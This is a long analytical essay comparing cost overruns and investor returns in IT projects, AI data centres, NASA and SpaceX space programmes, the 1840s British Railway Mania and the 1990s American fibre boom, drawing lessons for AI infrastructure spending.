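An older study by Sovacool and colleagues provides some independent support. According to Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects*, they examined 401 electricity projects in 57 countries and found that smaller, more modular ones overran less often. Because small projects also tend to be modular, the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of modularity.

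Falling panel prices may also explain part of solar farms' good record on cost. If a planner budgets at this year's price and panels are cheaper on delivery, the saving can cover overruns in installation. Repetition helped to bring prices down, but a project made of identical units would not have this saving if their price were stable or rising.

The site matters too. Railways consist of repeated lengths of track, yet they overrun far more than roads or transmission lines. CleanTechnica's *The Megaproject Paradox* (2023) reports Flyvbjerg's explanation that trains need gentle slopes, so railways require more tunnels. Engineers can route a road around a hill or string a power line down a cliff. Tunnelling exposes an otherwise repetitive project to the risk of bad ground.

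Even the same kind of railway costs very different amounts in different places. In 2014 the World Bank put the cost of the fastest lines at $17–21 million per kilometre in China, $25–39 million in France and $52 million in California. Differences in wages, land, regulation and experience must explain most of that gap, since the lines themselves are similar.

### The heavy tail of IT projects

IT projects show most clearly why an average can be a poor guide. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 projects that 872 firms and 104 American government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014, with estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. Most were small, with a median budget of $0.7 million. The true record is probably worse, because the sample leaves out cancelled projects and only 29 of the 367 companies approached agreed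 to supply data.

The median project cost what its planners had estimated, but projects cost 1.8 times their estimates on average. In the most extreme case, a firm budgeted $1,500 to customise workflow software and spent $425,000.

The researchers fitted a power law to the 495 projects, about one in ten, that cost more than twice their estimates. In a power law the probability of an outcome x is proportional to x raised to a negative exponent, −α, and here α was 2.3. The share of these projects that cost more than x times their estimates is therefore:

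(x / 2)^−1.3

Setting x to 4 gives 41%, so 41% of the projects that reached twice their budget went on to reach four times their budget. The same share of those went on to reach eight times, and so on. Under a normal distribution (the bell curve), each doubling would be much less likely than the one before.

The average cost of projects in this tail, as a multiple of their estimates, follows from α:

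average = 2 × (α − 1) / (α − 2)

With α at 2.3, the average is 8.7 times the estimate. When the researchers repeated the fit on random resamples of their data, α had a mean of 2.35 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Values of α within one standard deviation of that mean give averages from about 6 to about 15 times the estimate. The average is infinite if α is 2 or less. The variance is infinite if α is 3 or less, so the usual measure of uncertainty does not work.

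For projects that cost more than about seven times their estimate, the fitted α fell below 2, and the researchers conclude that the average overrun for IT projects does not exist. That is too strong for real companies, which cancel projects or go bankrupt before their losses become infinite, and relatively few projects overrun by that much. But a few extreme cases do change a sample's average a great deal. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) had found an average overrun of only 27% among 1,471 projects, a third of the later figure.

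Planners can avoid the problem by using percentiles instead of averages, as the British uplifts do. By the fitted formula, a budget of about 3.6 times the estimate would cover 95% of IT projects, and a budget of about 12 times the estimate would cover 99%. Few companies could hold such a reserve, so limiting the amount at stake in any one project is more practical.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the tail arises because parts of an IT system depend on one another. They simulated systems of 300 components in which an overrun in one component spread to every component connected to it, and the total costs followed a similar power law. However, they included two components with very many connections and allowed a single component to overrun by as much as the worst project in their data. The simulation shows that dependence can produce such a tail, but it doesn't establish that dependence caused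 the tail in real projects.

Delays were less extreme. For the 962 projects with schedule data, α was 3.3, so the average and variance both exist. Even so, about a quarter of the projects that ran more than 8% late took at least twice as long as planned.

### Which type an AI data centre is

Parts of a data centre campus resemble several of these project types. A planner can apply a separate base rate to each part of Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion campus: $11 billion of buildings, $2 billion of power supply and $28 billion of computing equipment.

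For the buildings, one can use the average overrun across all project types, 62%, though this is pessimistic because a data hall is much simpler than an opera house. For the power supply, one can use the 8% overrun for transmission lines. The computing equipment is harder to place. It consists of identical factory-made units, like a solar farm, for which the overrun is 1%, but it is also a large, interdependent IT system, and IT projects overrun by 73%.

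The buildings add $6.8 billion to the cost and the power supply adds $0.2 billion. If the equipment's cost overruns like a solar farm's, the equipment adds $0.3 billion, and the total overrun is $7.3 billion, or 18%. If it overruns like an IT project's, the equipment adds $20 billion, and the total overrun is 67%. Other ways of dividing the cost give the following results.

| Buildings / power / computing, share of cost | Overrun if computing is like a solar farm | Overrun if computing is like an IT project |
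|---|---|---|
| 20% / 5% / 75% | 14% | 68% |
| 27% / 5% / 68% (the campus above) | 18% | 67% |
| 40% / 10% / 50% | 26% | 62% |

The division of cost changes the forecast overrun by at most about 12 percentage points, while the choice of reference class for the computing equipment changes it by 36 to 54 points. The base rate for the buildings matters too. If the buildings overran by 16%, like fossil-fuel plants, and the equipment overran at the rate of solar projects, the $41 billion campus would overrun by only 5%.

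The solar figure is probably the closer guide to overruns on AI equipment. The IT projects in the database were mostly systems for managing supply chains, staff and business records, in which much of the cost is skilled labour and the requirements change along the way. A company that orders racks of chips at an agreed price faces little of that risk. It could still overrun if it sets its budget long before it orders, because chip prices may rise in the meantime, whereas solar developers benefited from falling prices.

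Adding up the parts does not account for how they depend on one another. The base rates describe stand-alone projects, but a data centre needs buildings, power, cooling and chips to work at the same time. This affects the schedule most, because the campus cannot open until its last essential part is ready. If buildings, power and equipment each independently had a 70% chance of being ready on time, the chance of all three being on time would be only 34%. The power supply accounts for 5% of the cost in this example, but it can delay the whole campus.

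Some of this risk depends on how a company gets its electricity. Transmission lines have one of the best records of any project type. But many AI companies now build gas-fired plants on site, and Boston University, where Sovacool works, lists gas-fired plants among the types with significant time and cost overruns.

### A small study of off-grid power

Occam Edge, which sells risk tracking to data centre investors and lenders, makes a more direct comparison in *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma*. It examined 18 off-grid power systems at data centres, gas export plants, mines and other industrial sites, and scored each project on five qualities: reuse of an earlier design, factory-built assembly, readiness of permits, a choice of suppliers, and standard connections between parts.

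Projects in the top third by score finished about two months late on average, and those in the bottom third about ten months late. The top third also took about five and a half months to go from announcement to the start of construction, compared with 25 months for the bottom third. At one Australian gold mine, the operator completed a 56 MW system on time and on budget in about a year, after building two others to the same modular design.

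The result supports the case for repetition, but only weakly. Each third contains about six projects, so the reported on-time rates of 67% and 33% mean that four projects finished on time in one third and two in the other. Occam Edge designed the score and has a commercial interest in showing that such scores predict delay.

The score also reflects factors other than repetition, including permit readiness. Projects that obtained permits within a year finished 1.4 months late on average, while those that needed more than three years finished 15 months late. The gap between high and low scorers may therefore be due as much to local regulation as to standard design. One of the low scorers, xAI's first Colossus site, had 300 MW of power running within four months because the company built before it had environmental permits. Delays measured across American data centres are a better guide to dates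 than these 18 projects.

The study is more useful for showing what a delay costs. Occam Edge estimates that each month's delay to a 1 GW campus postpones about $150 million of the developer's contracted income, so eight extra months would postpone $1.2 billion. A delay costs more if the chips are already on site, because the equipment loses value whether or not it has power. Spread over the six years that Google expects its servers to last, $28 billion of equipment loses about $3.1 billion in value in eight months.

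## Space programmes: Apollo, the Shuttle and SpaceX

The builders of a railway or a solar farm know that trains and panels work, but a space programme often has to raise money before anyone has built its central technology. AI companies do the same when they raise money by promising what future models will do.

### Apollo: a fixed goal and a large reserve

In 1961 NASA engineers estimated that landing people on the Moon would cost $10 billion. James Webb, who ran the agency, objected that they were assuming everything would work every time, and they raised the figure to $13 billion. Webb then told Congress to expect more than $20 billion, and explained to his staff that he had "put an administrator's discount on it". *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program* retells this story from Piers Bizony's book about Webb. The NASA history *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* also gives about $20 billion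 as the agency's initial estimate.

Apollo cost $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. Without adjusting for inflation, the final cost was 158% above the engineers' first estimate, 98% above their second and 29% above Webb's. Adjusting for inflation would lower all three percentages.

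The size of Webb's error also depends on what his figure included. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, separates $20.6 billion of direct costs, for spacecraft, rockets and operations, from $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overheads. If Webb meant only the direct costs, he was almost exactly right.

Webb raised the estimate from $13 billion to $20 billion, an uplift of 54%. The British government later set an uplift of 57% for railways, at a 20% risk of overrun. Webb had no finished Moon programmes to consult and relied on his own judgement.

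Apollo met President Kennedy's deadline of a Moon landing before the end of the 1960s, landing astronauts in July 1969, partly because its funding came early. Spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing, while engineers were still solving the hardest problems. The Planetary Society argues that few later NASA programmes had money when they needed it, and that most missed their original schedules as a result. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's spending up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars. He expects Artemis, NASA's current programme to return to the Moon, to spend roughly $105 billion by the same point.

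The goal also helped, because anyone could tell whether astronauts had landed and nobody changed the target along the way. When problems arose, NASA could spend more to keep the date, whereas managers with a fixed yearly budget usually have to move the date. Nobody expected Apollo to earn its money back. Political support eventually faded, as Webb had feared, but it lasted long enough for six landings before the programme ended.

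Apollo cannot supply a base rate, because it is a single programme and people remember it for its success. But it shows that a very uncertain technical project can meet its deadline if its funder will pay almost any price.

### The Shuttle: a promised ability that paid for the project on paper

After Apollo, NASA wanted a reusable spacecraft, but White House budget officials doubted that crewed flight was worth its cost. NASA therefore argued that if one reusable vehicle launched every civil, military and commercial satellite, the cost of each launch would fall sharply.

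The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the inquiry into the loss of the Shuttle Columbia, describes how combining all the payloads produced a projected 50 flights a year, which justified the investment "at least on paper". In early 1972 NASA's leaders told the White House that they could develop the Shuttle for $5.15 billion and fly it for $7.7 million a flight. Many officials knew that the supporting studies were too optimistic. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed NASA's estimates in 1973, when NASA planned 581 flights. By the end of 1990 the Shuttle had flown fewer than 40 times.

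| | Promise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | The budget | 15% over budget |
| First launch | March 1978 | April 1981 |
| Preparation for the next flight | 10 working days | 67 days on average in late 1985 |
| Flights per year | 50 | 9 in 1985, the best year; 4.7 on average in 1991–2010 |

The Shuttle's development cost overrun was only a third of the average for railways, so it looks fairly successful if judged by its construction budget. But its shortfall in use was 91% in 1991–2010, compared with an average of 51% for rail passengers.

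The $5.5 billion ceiling on development spending also added to later costs. It led NASA to choose solid-fuel boosters, which were cheaper to develop than liquid-fuel ones but which NASA expected to cost more to operate.

*Space Shuttle Costs* (Pielke, 2011) gives total spending of $192 billion in 2010 dollars for 131 flights, or about $1.5 billion each. Leaving out the years before regular operations lowers the average to $1.2 billion. NASA had promised $7.7 million per flight, or about $33 million in 2010 dollars using the price index in Pielke's data. The lower average is roughly 36 times that.

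The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives a much smaller ratio. It puts the cost of a mission in the mid-1980s at over $140 million, seven times the projection after adjusting for inflation. The difference probably comes from shared costs, since the programme spent $3.1 billion in 1985, or about $350 million for each of that year's nine flights.

Most of the Shuttle programme's spending did not depend on how often the Shuttle flew. In 2010 dollars, the programme cost $5.6 billion in 1985, with nine flights, and $3.8 billion in 2003, with one. The cost per flight therefore rose when there were fewer flights, which explains most, but not all, of the gap between the promised and actual cost per flight. Even if the Shuttle had flown 50 times a year at the programme's average annual cost of $4.7 billion between 1991 and 2010, each flight would have cost $94 million, nearly three times the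 promised amount.

Early sales of Shuttle launches gave a misleading picture of demand. By the end of 1985 NASA had orders for 44 commercial launches, but it had been charging $42 million a launch, less than a third of the cost, to compete with the European rocket Ariane. The orders did not show whether customers would pay the full price.

In 1992 Pielke and his colleague Radford Byerly used the Shuttle's first eight years of operation to forecast its next 20. They expected eight flights a year at $800 million each, but the programme managed 4.7 a year at about $1 billion each. They were too optimistic about both, though the actual cost per flight fell in the middle of the range they had published. They overestimated the flight rate by 70%, whereas NASA's original figure was more than ten times too high. Pielke and Byerly's forecast is better evidence for the outside view than the Hong Kong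 road study, because they made it before the outcome was known.

### The Webb telescope and the Space Launch System

The size of the James Webb Space Telescope's cost overrun depends on which estimate it is measured against, as it did for the Hong Kong roads. Fox News reported in 2019 that the first cost estimates were as low as $1 billion, with a launch in 2007. NASA set a formal baseline in 2009 and revised it twice.

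| Estimate | Cost | Launch date | Increase to the last estimate of $9.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest | As low as $1 billion | 2007 | Up to about 870% |
| 2009 baseline | Just under $5 billion | June 2014 | 95% |
| 2011 revision | $8.8 billion | October 2018 | 10% |
| 2018 revision | $9.7 billion | March 2021 | None |

GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2014) reports that NASA raised the project's cost by 78% and delayed its launch by 52 months in 2011. It found the project to be meeting its commitments in 2014. The GAO attributes the 2018 revision to problems that appeared when engineers assembled and tested the telescope. Testing the parts separately had not revealed how they would work together. The telescope launched in December 2021.

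The Space Launch System (SLS) is the heavy rocket that NASA designed to carry astronauts beyond Earth orbit after the Shuttle retired. *James Webb Space Telescope, SLS Megarocket Drive Up Cost and Schedule Growth* reports that by 2019 its cost had risen 10% above the 2014 baseline, to $10.7 billion, and it was at least 19 months late. The main contractor, Boeing, had underestimated the work of assembling the engine section. The rocket first flew in 2022, four years late. The rocket and its ground systems together overran by $3.6 billion, according to figures quoted in NASA Watch's *GAO Report*.

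The latest yearly audit, GAO's *NASA* (2026), covers 36 major projects. Orion, the capsule that rides on the SLS, was originally expected to cost $11.3 billion and fly a crew by April 2023. It flew a crew around the Moon in April 2026, three years late, and cost $14.8 billion, 31% over its estimate. An upgraded SLS had risen in cost from $4.95 billion to $5.18 billion when NASA discontinued it in 2026.

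Discontinued projects drop out of the overrun statistics, although the money spent on them may have bought nothing. During the auditors' review, NASA stopped or paused seven of the 36 projects and cancelled an eighth. Policy changes and proposed budget cuts caused some of these decisions, so eight in 36 may not be a typical share.

GAO's *NASA* (2025) found that 30 of 53 major projects since 2009 kept development costs less than 15% above the baseline. Three projects for returning to the Moon accounted for almost half of the total overrun. Budgets now include reserves that NASA's headquarters can release, which may partly explain why many projects stayed near their baselines. The large overruns were mostly in the agency's biggest and most complex new systems.

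### What SpaceX spent, and when it delivered

The outside view was far too pessimistic about SpaceX, the rocket company that Elon Musk founded in 2002. In 2010 NASA estimated what SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket should have cost to develop, using a model based on the costs of earlier spacecraft. NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) reports these estimates and a later set that NASA calculated after visiting the company. Under a cost-plus contract, the government pays the builder's costs and a fee, while under a fixed-price contract the builder absorbs any overrun.

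| Assumptions | Estimated cost (2010 dollars) |
|---|---|
| NASA's usual way of working | $3.98 billion |
| A more commercial way of working | $1.70 billion |
| Corrected data, cost-plus contract | $1.38 billion |
| Corrected data, fixed-price contract | $0.44 billion |

SpaceX told the House Science Committee in 2011 that NASA had verified its spending at about $300 million for Falcon 9 and $90 million for its smaller predecessor, Falcon 1. The first estimate was therefore about ten times the two rockets' combined cost.

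Part of the error arose because the analysts had not known how much SpaceX reused from Falcon 1 and had counted some of the rocket's structure as electronics. With the same corrected data, the model gave a cost three times higher for a cost-plus contract than for a fixed-price one, mainly because it assumed more government oversight and less stable requirements. But the fixed-price estimate left out the fee, programme support and contingency, and NASA produced it after learning what SpaceX had spent, so its accuracy does not count as a successful prediction.

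SpaceX attributed the low cost to a small workforce, few layers of management, and little subcontracting. It estimated that each dollar paid to a subcontractor really cost $3 to $5, because of the subcontractor's overhead and profit. NASA did not analyse these explanations in detail.

SpaceX also delivered the cheap launches that NASA had promised from the Shuttle. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018) compares $54,500 per kilogram to low orbit on the Shuttle with $2,720 on Falcon 9, a twentyfold reduction. The Shuttle figure is a full cost and the Falcon 9 figure is an advertised price, but that difference is too small to explain the gap. Reusing rockets, the idea behind the Shuttle, became cheap more than 30 years after the Shuttle first flew.

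SpaceX has been much less reliable about dates. Its capsule for carrying astronauts to the space station was due in April 2017 and was ready in November 2020, 43 months late. In 2026 the GAO found that two key demonstrations for the lunar lander SpaceX is building for NASA were more than a year behind schedule.

### NASA and SpaceX compared

*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compared 181 NASA missions from 1963 to 2019 with 22 SpaceX missions from 2002 to 2021. The study had cost data for 118 NASA missions and 16 SpaceX missions, and data on schedule overruns for 122 NASA missions and 15 SpaceX missions.

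| | NASA | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost overrun | 90.0% | 1.1% |
| Median cost overrun | 45.8% | 1.5% |
| Missions over budget | 9 in 10 | 5 in 10 |
| Average time from decision to first launch | 82.3 months | 49.2 months |
| Average schedule overrun | 57.2% | 39.8% |
| Missions behind schedule | 9 in 10 | 10 in 10 |

SpaceX worked faster, but it also promised earlier dates. The difference in schedule overruns was not statistically significant, though a real difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 15. On average, SpaceX delivered in four years what it had promised in three. Ansar and Flyvbjerg think the ambitious dates were mostly deliberate, because Musk uses them to motivate staff and attract customers and investors.

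They attribute SpaceX's lower costs to its platform strategy of repeating and gradually improving one design, while NASA designs each mission afresh. This is the modularity argument applied to rockets.

The cost comparison between NASA and SpaceX is weaker than it appears. For NASA, the baseline is the agency's own estimate when it decided to go ahead. For SpaceX, it is the price the company bid, and the final cost is what the customer paid. Under a fixed-price contract, that payment barely changes even if the company spends far more than it expected. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge the different baselines but reply that SpaceX could not have stayed solvent while bidding at a tenth of its costs. That supports their finding that SpaceX is much cheaper, but does not show how accurately SpaceX forecasts its own costs.

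Boeing had the same kind of fixed-price contract as SpaceX to build a crew capsule. According to the GAO, the value of Boeing's contract rose by 8%, from $4.23 billion to $4.56 billion, while its date slipped from August 2017 to the autumn of 2026. Measured by what the customer paid, the project was almost on budget despite being nine years late. The case also suggests that fixed prices alone do not produce results like SpaceX's, a point The Space Review makes about several of NASA's newer contracts.

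The other objection is that NASA and SpaceX do different work. SpaceX mostly carries cargo and people to orbit, repeatedly, while NASA's missions include telescopes and planetary probes that nobody has built before. Hylan, Crooke and Bolcar (2019), in *Managing Flagship Missions to Reduce Cost and Schedule*, argue that the many interlocking systems in NASA's largest science missions create risk, which affects cost and schedule. NASA cannot refine a telescope like Webb over twenty versions if it needs only one. The fairest comparisons are for the same job, as with the Falcon 9 estimates and the two crew capsules. SpaceX comes out well ahead in both, though by much less than the gap between overruns of 90% and 1% suggests.

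### Features that AI development shares, and those it does not

AI developers face some of the same difficulties as these programmes. They cannot be sure what a larger model will do until they train it, just as NASA could not know in 1972 how long it would take to prepare a Shuttle for its next flight. A few companies order much of the new computing capacity, so plans for it depend on their decisions, as the Shuttle's 50 flights depended on the Department of Defense. Prestige can also win approval for a project despite weak forecasts. NASA's administrator told the White House that it was "unthinkable" for America to be absent from space while others were there. President Nixon approved the Shuttle for that reason and for the jobs it would bring, not because of the cost calculations.

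Apollo and Webb had no paying users during development, whereas AI companies sell one model while they build the next. They learn early from sales whether customers find the product useful, but sales below cost, like the Shuttle's 44 orders, do not prove that demand is profitable.

AI developers can also test more cheaply. The Shuttle carried two astronauts on its first flight to orbit, whereas an AI company can train many small models before it pays for a large one, and can withdraw a model that works badly. SpaceX had both advantages, since customers paid for launches while its engineers improved the rocket from one flight to the next. It is the closest of the three space cases to AI development. Its costs fell sharply, but every mission in the sample with schedule data ran late.

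## British railways in the 1840s and American fibre in the 1990s: what investors earned

The companies that built Britain's railways in the 1840s and America's long-distance fibre networks in the 1990s raised money from private investors, raced one another to build, and could only guess how many customers they would find. AI companies are in much the same position, so these two booms are a closer guide to what AI investors may earn than NASA's projects, which used public money and never had to earn it back.

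### How much of the planned railway network opened

A British railway company needed Parliament's approval, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell land for the track. Subscribers paid a deposit of 10% of the share price, and the company collected the rest in instalments, known as calls, during construction.

In 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and Parliament authorised only 91 more. During the "Railway Mania" that followed, it authorised 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then 1,354 in 1847 and 371 in 1848 (Odlyzko, 2010, *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*). In November 1845 *The Times* listed 1,263 new projects that would have needed £563 million, slightly more than Britain's GDP that year. In its next session Parliament authorised £95 million of share capital.

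By 1852 the network had grown by about 5,300 miles, or 54% of the 9,800 miles authorised in 1844–48. Odlyzko gives about 60%, but his total seems to include the lines that already existed. Companies abandoned or postponed the rest, and later builders revived some of it. Van Nieuwerburgh similarly assumes that builders will never complete 43% of the 527 GW of new American data-centre capacity in his model, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).

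Railway construction continued long after investors had lost their enthusiasm. Railway shares peaked in the summer of 1845, but construction spending peaked in 1847, at £44 million. Even in 1850, when shares were close to their lowest, companies spent more on construction than in any year before 1845. A half-built railway earns nothing, so shareholders preferred to finish the lines for a small return.

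### Forecast and actual returns

Britain's smaller railway boom of the 1830s made money for investors. *This time is different* (Odlyzko, 2010) presents it as a rare case of a wildly speculative mania that was profitable. Comparing it with the 1840s boom shows which errors in the forecasts mattered.

Specialists called traffic takers forecast the revenue of British railways. They counted the coaches and wagons on existing roads, assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches did, and multiplied by the expected fare. The method worked well in the 1830s, largely because its errors cancelled out. On the Edinburgh and Glasgow line, for example, fares were 35% lower, journeys 20% shorter and passengers 50% more numerous than forecast.

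| | Boom of the 1830s | Boom of the 1840s |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast return on capital | 11.7% a year | 7% a year |
| Construction cost | 70–100% above forecast | About 50% above forecast |
| Revenue | About as forecast, by 1845 | 30–40% below forecast |
| Running costs, as a share of revenue | 42%, against 33% forecast | About 50%, against 40% forecast |
| Return implied by these figures | 5–6% | 2.3–2.7% |

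The last row follows from the others:

actual return = forecast return × (actual revenue / forecast revenue) × (actual profit margin / forecast profit margin) ÷ (actual cost / forecast cost)

For the 1840s, the middle of the revenue range gives a return of 7% × 0.65 × (0.50 / 0.60) ÷ 1.5, or 2.5%. British government bonds then paid about 3%, and secured loans to businesses about 4%.

The calculation agrees fairly well with what railways paid out. Odlyzko reports dividends of 5–6% for the lines of the 1830s. For the later period, Campbell's *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012) found that established railways paid 2.9% of the capital invested in them by the end of 1850.

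Costs overran badly in the railway booms of both the 1830s and the 1840s, and the 50% overrun of the 1840s is close to the 45% average that Flyvbjerg found for later railways. The 1830s boom still paid because forecast returns were so high that investors could lose half of them and still do better than they would have elsewhere. By the 1840s the forecast return was only 7%, and a 50% cost overrun alone would have cut it to 4.7%. The shortfall in revenue then wiped out most of the remaining return.

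Most investors saw even the 7% as a cautious minimum and hoped for 10%. When the chairman of one large railway said in August 1846 that he doubted it could keep up its dividend, its shares fell about 5% within two days.

Railway lines authorised later earned less. A committee of shareholders that investigated the York and North Midland Railway calculated returns of 7.65% on lines authorised before 1845, 4.15% on those authorised in 1845 and 0.07% on those authorised in 1846. Companies had built the busiest routes first, and many of the later lines carried less traffic or competed with existing ones.

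The same thing happened nationally. Campbell reports that between 1843 and 1846 the ten largest railways increased their passenger receipts by 41% while their mileage grew by 25%. Between 1847 and 1850 their total receipts rose by 44%, but their mileage rose by 110%.

### What shareholders earned

Campbell's index of established railway shares rose from 1,000 in January 1843 to 1,717 in August 1845 and ended 1850 at 734. With dividends included, it ended at 1,067. An investor who held these shares for the full eight years therefore earned about 0.8% a year, while shares in banks, insurers, canals and other companies returned about 5.8% a year. Someone who bought at the peak had lost 44% by the end of 1850, even after dividends.

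The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway. The shares originally cost £50, rose to £120 and paid a 10% dividend for some years. By the end of 1849 they were worth £20, and she doubted they would pay any dividend.

Other investors did better. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) reports that shares in new companies often rose as soon as trading began, so the largest gains went to people who had subscribed before the listing. Holders of bonds and of preference shares, which companies paid before ordinary shares, almost always did very well too. So did the owners of small lines that larger railways bought or leased at prices based on high expected profits, and the larger railways' ordinary shareholders bore the cost.

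### Whether investors should have known

Odlyzko argues that simple arithmetic would have exposed the problem by the middle of 1846. Supporters of the boom wanted at least 20,000 miles of railway at about £20,000 a mile, or £400 million in total. A 10% return would be £40 million a year. If running the trains took a third of revenue, customers would have had to pay £60 million a year, ten times what they paid in 1845 and more than a tenth of GDP. They paid £15 million in 1852.

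The enthusiasts were right about the technology but expected it to succeed too soon. Railway revenue reached £109 million in 1905, or 6% of GDP, and the network had about 24,000 miles by the early 1920s.

Many people warned against the boom, including *The Times*, the *Economist* and the businessman James Morrison, but they mostly feared that railways would drain money from the rest of the economy. They assumed the lines themselves would be profitable, and Morrison complained that they would be too profitable, so the warnings may have encouraged investors.

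Campbell thinks that investors were short-sighted but rational. For each of 417 weeks, he compared the dividend yields of railways (the dividend as a share of the price) with those of other companies. A low yield means that investors are paying a lot for each pound of dividend, which makes sense if they expect dividends to grow. Without allowing for growth, Campbell found that railways looked significantly overpriced in 80 weeks. The overpricing disappeared when he allowed for the actual change in dividends over the next two years, but it reappeared in 41 weeks when he allowed for six years. Investors seem to have forecast dividends well for about two years ahead and badly after that.

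He thinks they had good reasons for not seeing further ahead. Most railways had paid dividends only since 1840, and few people could have predicted the potato blight of 1845 or the financial crisis of 1847.

Inexperience explains little of how investors fared. Campbell and Turner examined the official lists of subscribers and found that women and clergymen, the stereotypical naive investors, had provided 1.2% of the capital, while merchants had provided 30.7%. Railway directors and other insiders also invested heavily, but did no better than other experienced investors. Campbell and Turner's earlier paper, *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’* (2010), tested whether prices had fallen because railways had become so widespread that their risks affected the whole economy, and found little evidence for this.

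Campbell's result shows that the prices made sense to someone looking two years ahead. But a railway lasts for decades, and investors could have foreseen some of what went wrong. They could not have predicted the harvests, but Parliament's approvals were public, and by August 1846 they implied a network about four times as large as the existing one. Odlyzko has the stronger case on that point. Either way, the presence of many experienced investors was not evidence that the lines would be profitable.

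### American fibre

The fibre boom relied on a claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce published this estimate in April 1998, citing UUNET, one of the largest internet network companies. At that rate traffic would grow more than twelvefold in a year and almost 2,000-fold in three years. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* found that traffic was actually growing by about 100% a year, or eightfold in three years. The claim had been roughly true for a while in 1995 and 1996, when traffic doubled every three or four months.

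Odlyzko traced the figure's history in a message headed *off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*. The government had taken it from a paper by the search company Inktomi, which attributed it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET. But in a talk at Stanford in May 2000, O'Dell described the capacity of UUNET's network, rather than its traffic, as doubling every four months. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. At those rates the share of capacity in use falls by three-quarters every year, so a network that was half full would be about 3% full two years later.

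Capital spending by listed American telecoms companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. By a common estimate, companies laid about 80 million miles of fibre in the United States between 1996 and 2001, counting each strand separately. In 2002 they were using 2.7% of the country's fibre.

The 2.7% figure exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the fibre itself, so it makes sense to lay spare strands, called dark fibre, and add the electronics later. Better equipment also let each strand carry many signals at once, using different colours of light, so companies needed fewer strands than they had planned for. The fall in prices and the bankruptcies are better evidence that companies had built too much.

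Several companies had built along the same routes, mostly with borrowed money. As they competed for customers, the price of long-distance capacity fell by roughly 90% on many routes. Global Crossing, which had laid cables around the world, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, went bankrupt that July with $41 billion of debt, then the largest American bankruptcy. Shareholders in both companies lost everything, and lenders lost much of their money.

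Fraud delayed the discovery in both booms. WorldCom overstated its profits by billions of dollars, and George Hudson, the best-known railway promoter of the 1840s, used what Odlyzko calls "creative accounting" until his companies' shareholders found out in 1849.

### Investors, later buyers and the public

Most of the people who eventually gained from these booms had not paid for the networks.

| | British railways | American fibre |
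|---|---|---|
| First shareholders | About 0.8% a year over eight years | Total loss in the bankrupt companies, about two years after shares peaked |
| Buyers after the crash | Could buy shares in 1849, four years after the peak, at their lowest price of the century | Bought networks in 2002–05 for a small part of their cost |
| The public | Used each line as it opened; revenue per mile regained its 1845 level in 1856 | Had cheap capacity from about 2002; video services used it heavily from about 2005 |

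Global Crossing is the clearest example of a cheap purchase. In 2003 ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, paid $250 million for 61.5% of it. Even at that price, the investment was slow to pay off. Global Crossing needed more money from ST Telemedia, and Level 3, another network company, didn't buy it until 2011, for about $3 billion including debt.

Google began to acquire dark fibre around 2005, the year YouTube started, and Netflix began streaming films in 2007. Parekh (2026), who led internet research at Goldman Sachs in the 1990s, says in *‘Bigger than a Breadbox’ in AI. Capex, Gemini & DeepSeek. ARD #170* that his work helped to finance fibre that now delivers Netflix videos. Most of the companies that used the network most profitably did not exist, or did not need it, when investors paid to build it.

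The public's gain is harder to measure. In another paper, Odlyzko writes that it is easy to argue that the Railway Mania benefited the British economy as a whole. In the 1840s the price of coal could double within a dozen miles of the mine if it travelled by road, so a railway was worth far more to a town than the fares it collected. But measuring the benefit would require knowing what Britain would have built without the mania. The economist Mark Casson, whose work Campbell summarises, concluded that rival companies had duplicated many lines and built too large a network. Odlyzko (2016) replies that a central plan would probably have been even less efficient, because few people in the 1840s understood how railways created economic growth.

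The later gains depended on embankments and glass fibre staying useful for decades, which let new owners wait for customers. Chips age much faster, so someone who bought a bankrupt AI data centre after five years would get a building and a power connection, but equipment of uncertain value.

### How large each boom was

Headlines such as TechCentral's *AI spending now dwarfs the railway and dot-com booms* (2026) often rank AI against these booms by size. The usual measure is investment as a share of GDP, but estimates for the same boom differ widely.

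Van Nieuwerburgh has put AI spending at 2.8% of GDP, according to Columbia Business School, and later at 3.63%. He also raised his figure for telecoms from 0.8% to 1.10%. The analyst Paul Kedrosky, quoted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), compares booms at their peaks instead. Juniewicz (2026) gives the narrowest count of AI spending, in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, published by Epoch AI. The British averages below come from Odlyzko's yearly figures for investment and GDP.

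| Boom | Period | Share of GDP | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847, the peak year | 7.3% | Odlyzko |
| British railways | Average, 1845–50 | 4.6% | From Odlyzko's figures |
| British railways | Average, 1840–50 | 3.2% | From Odlyzko's figures |
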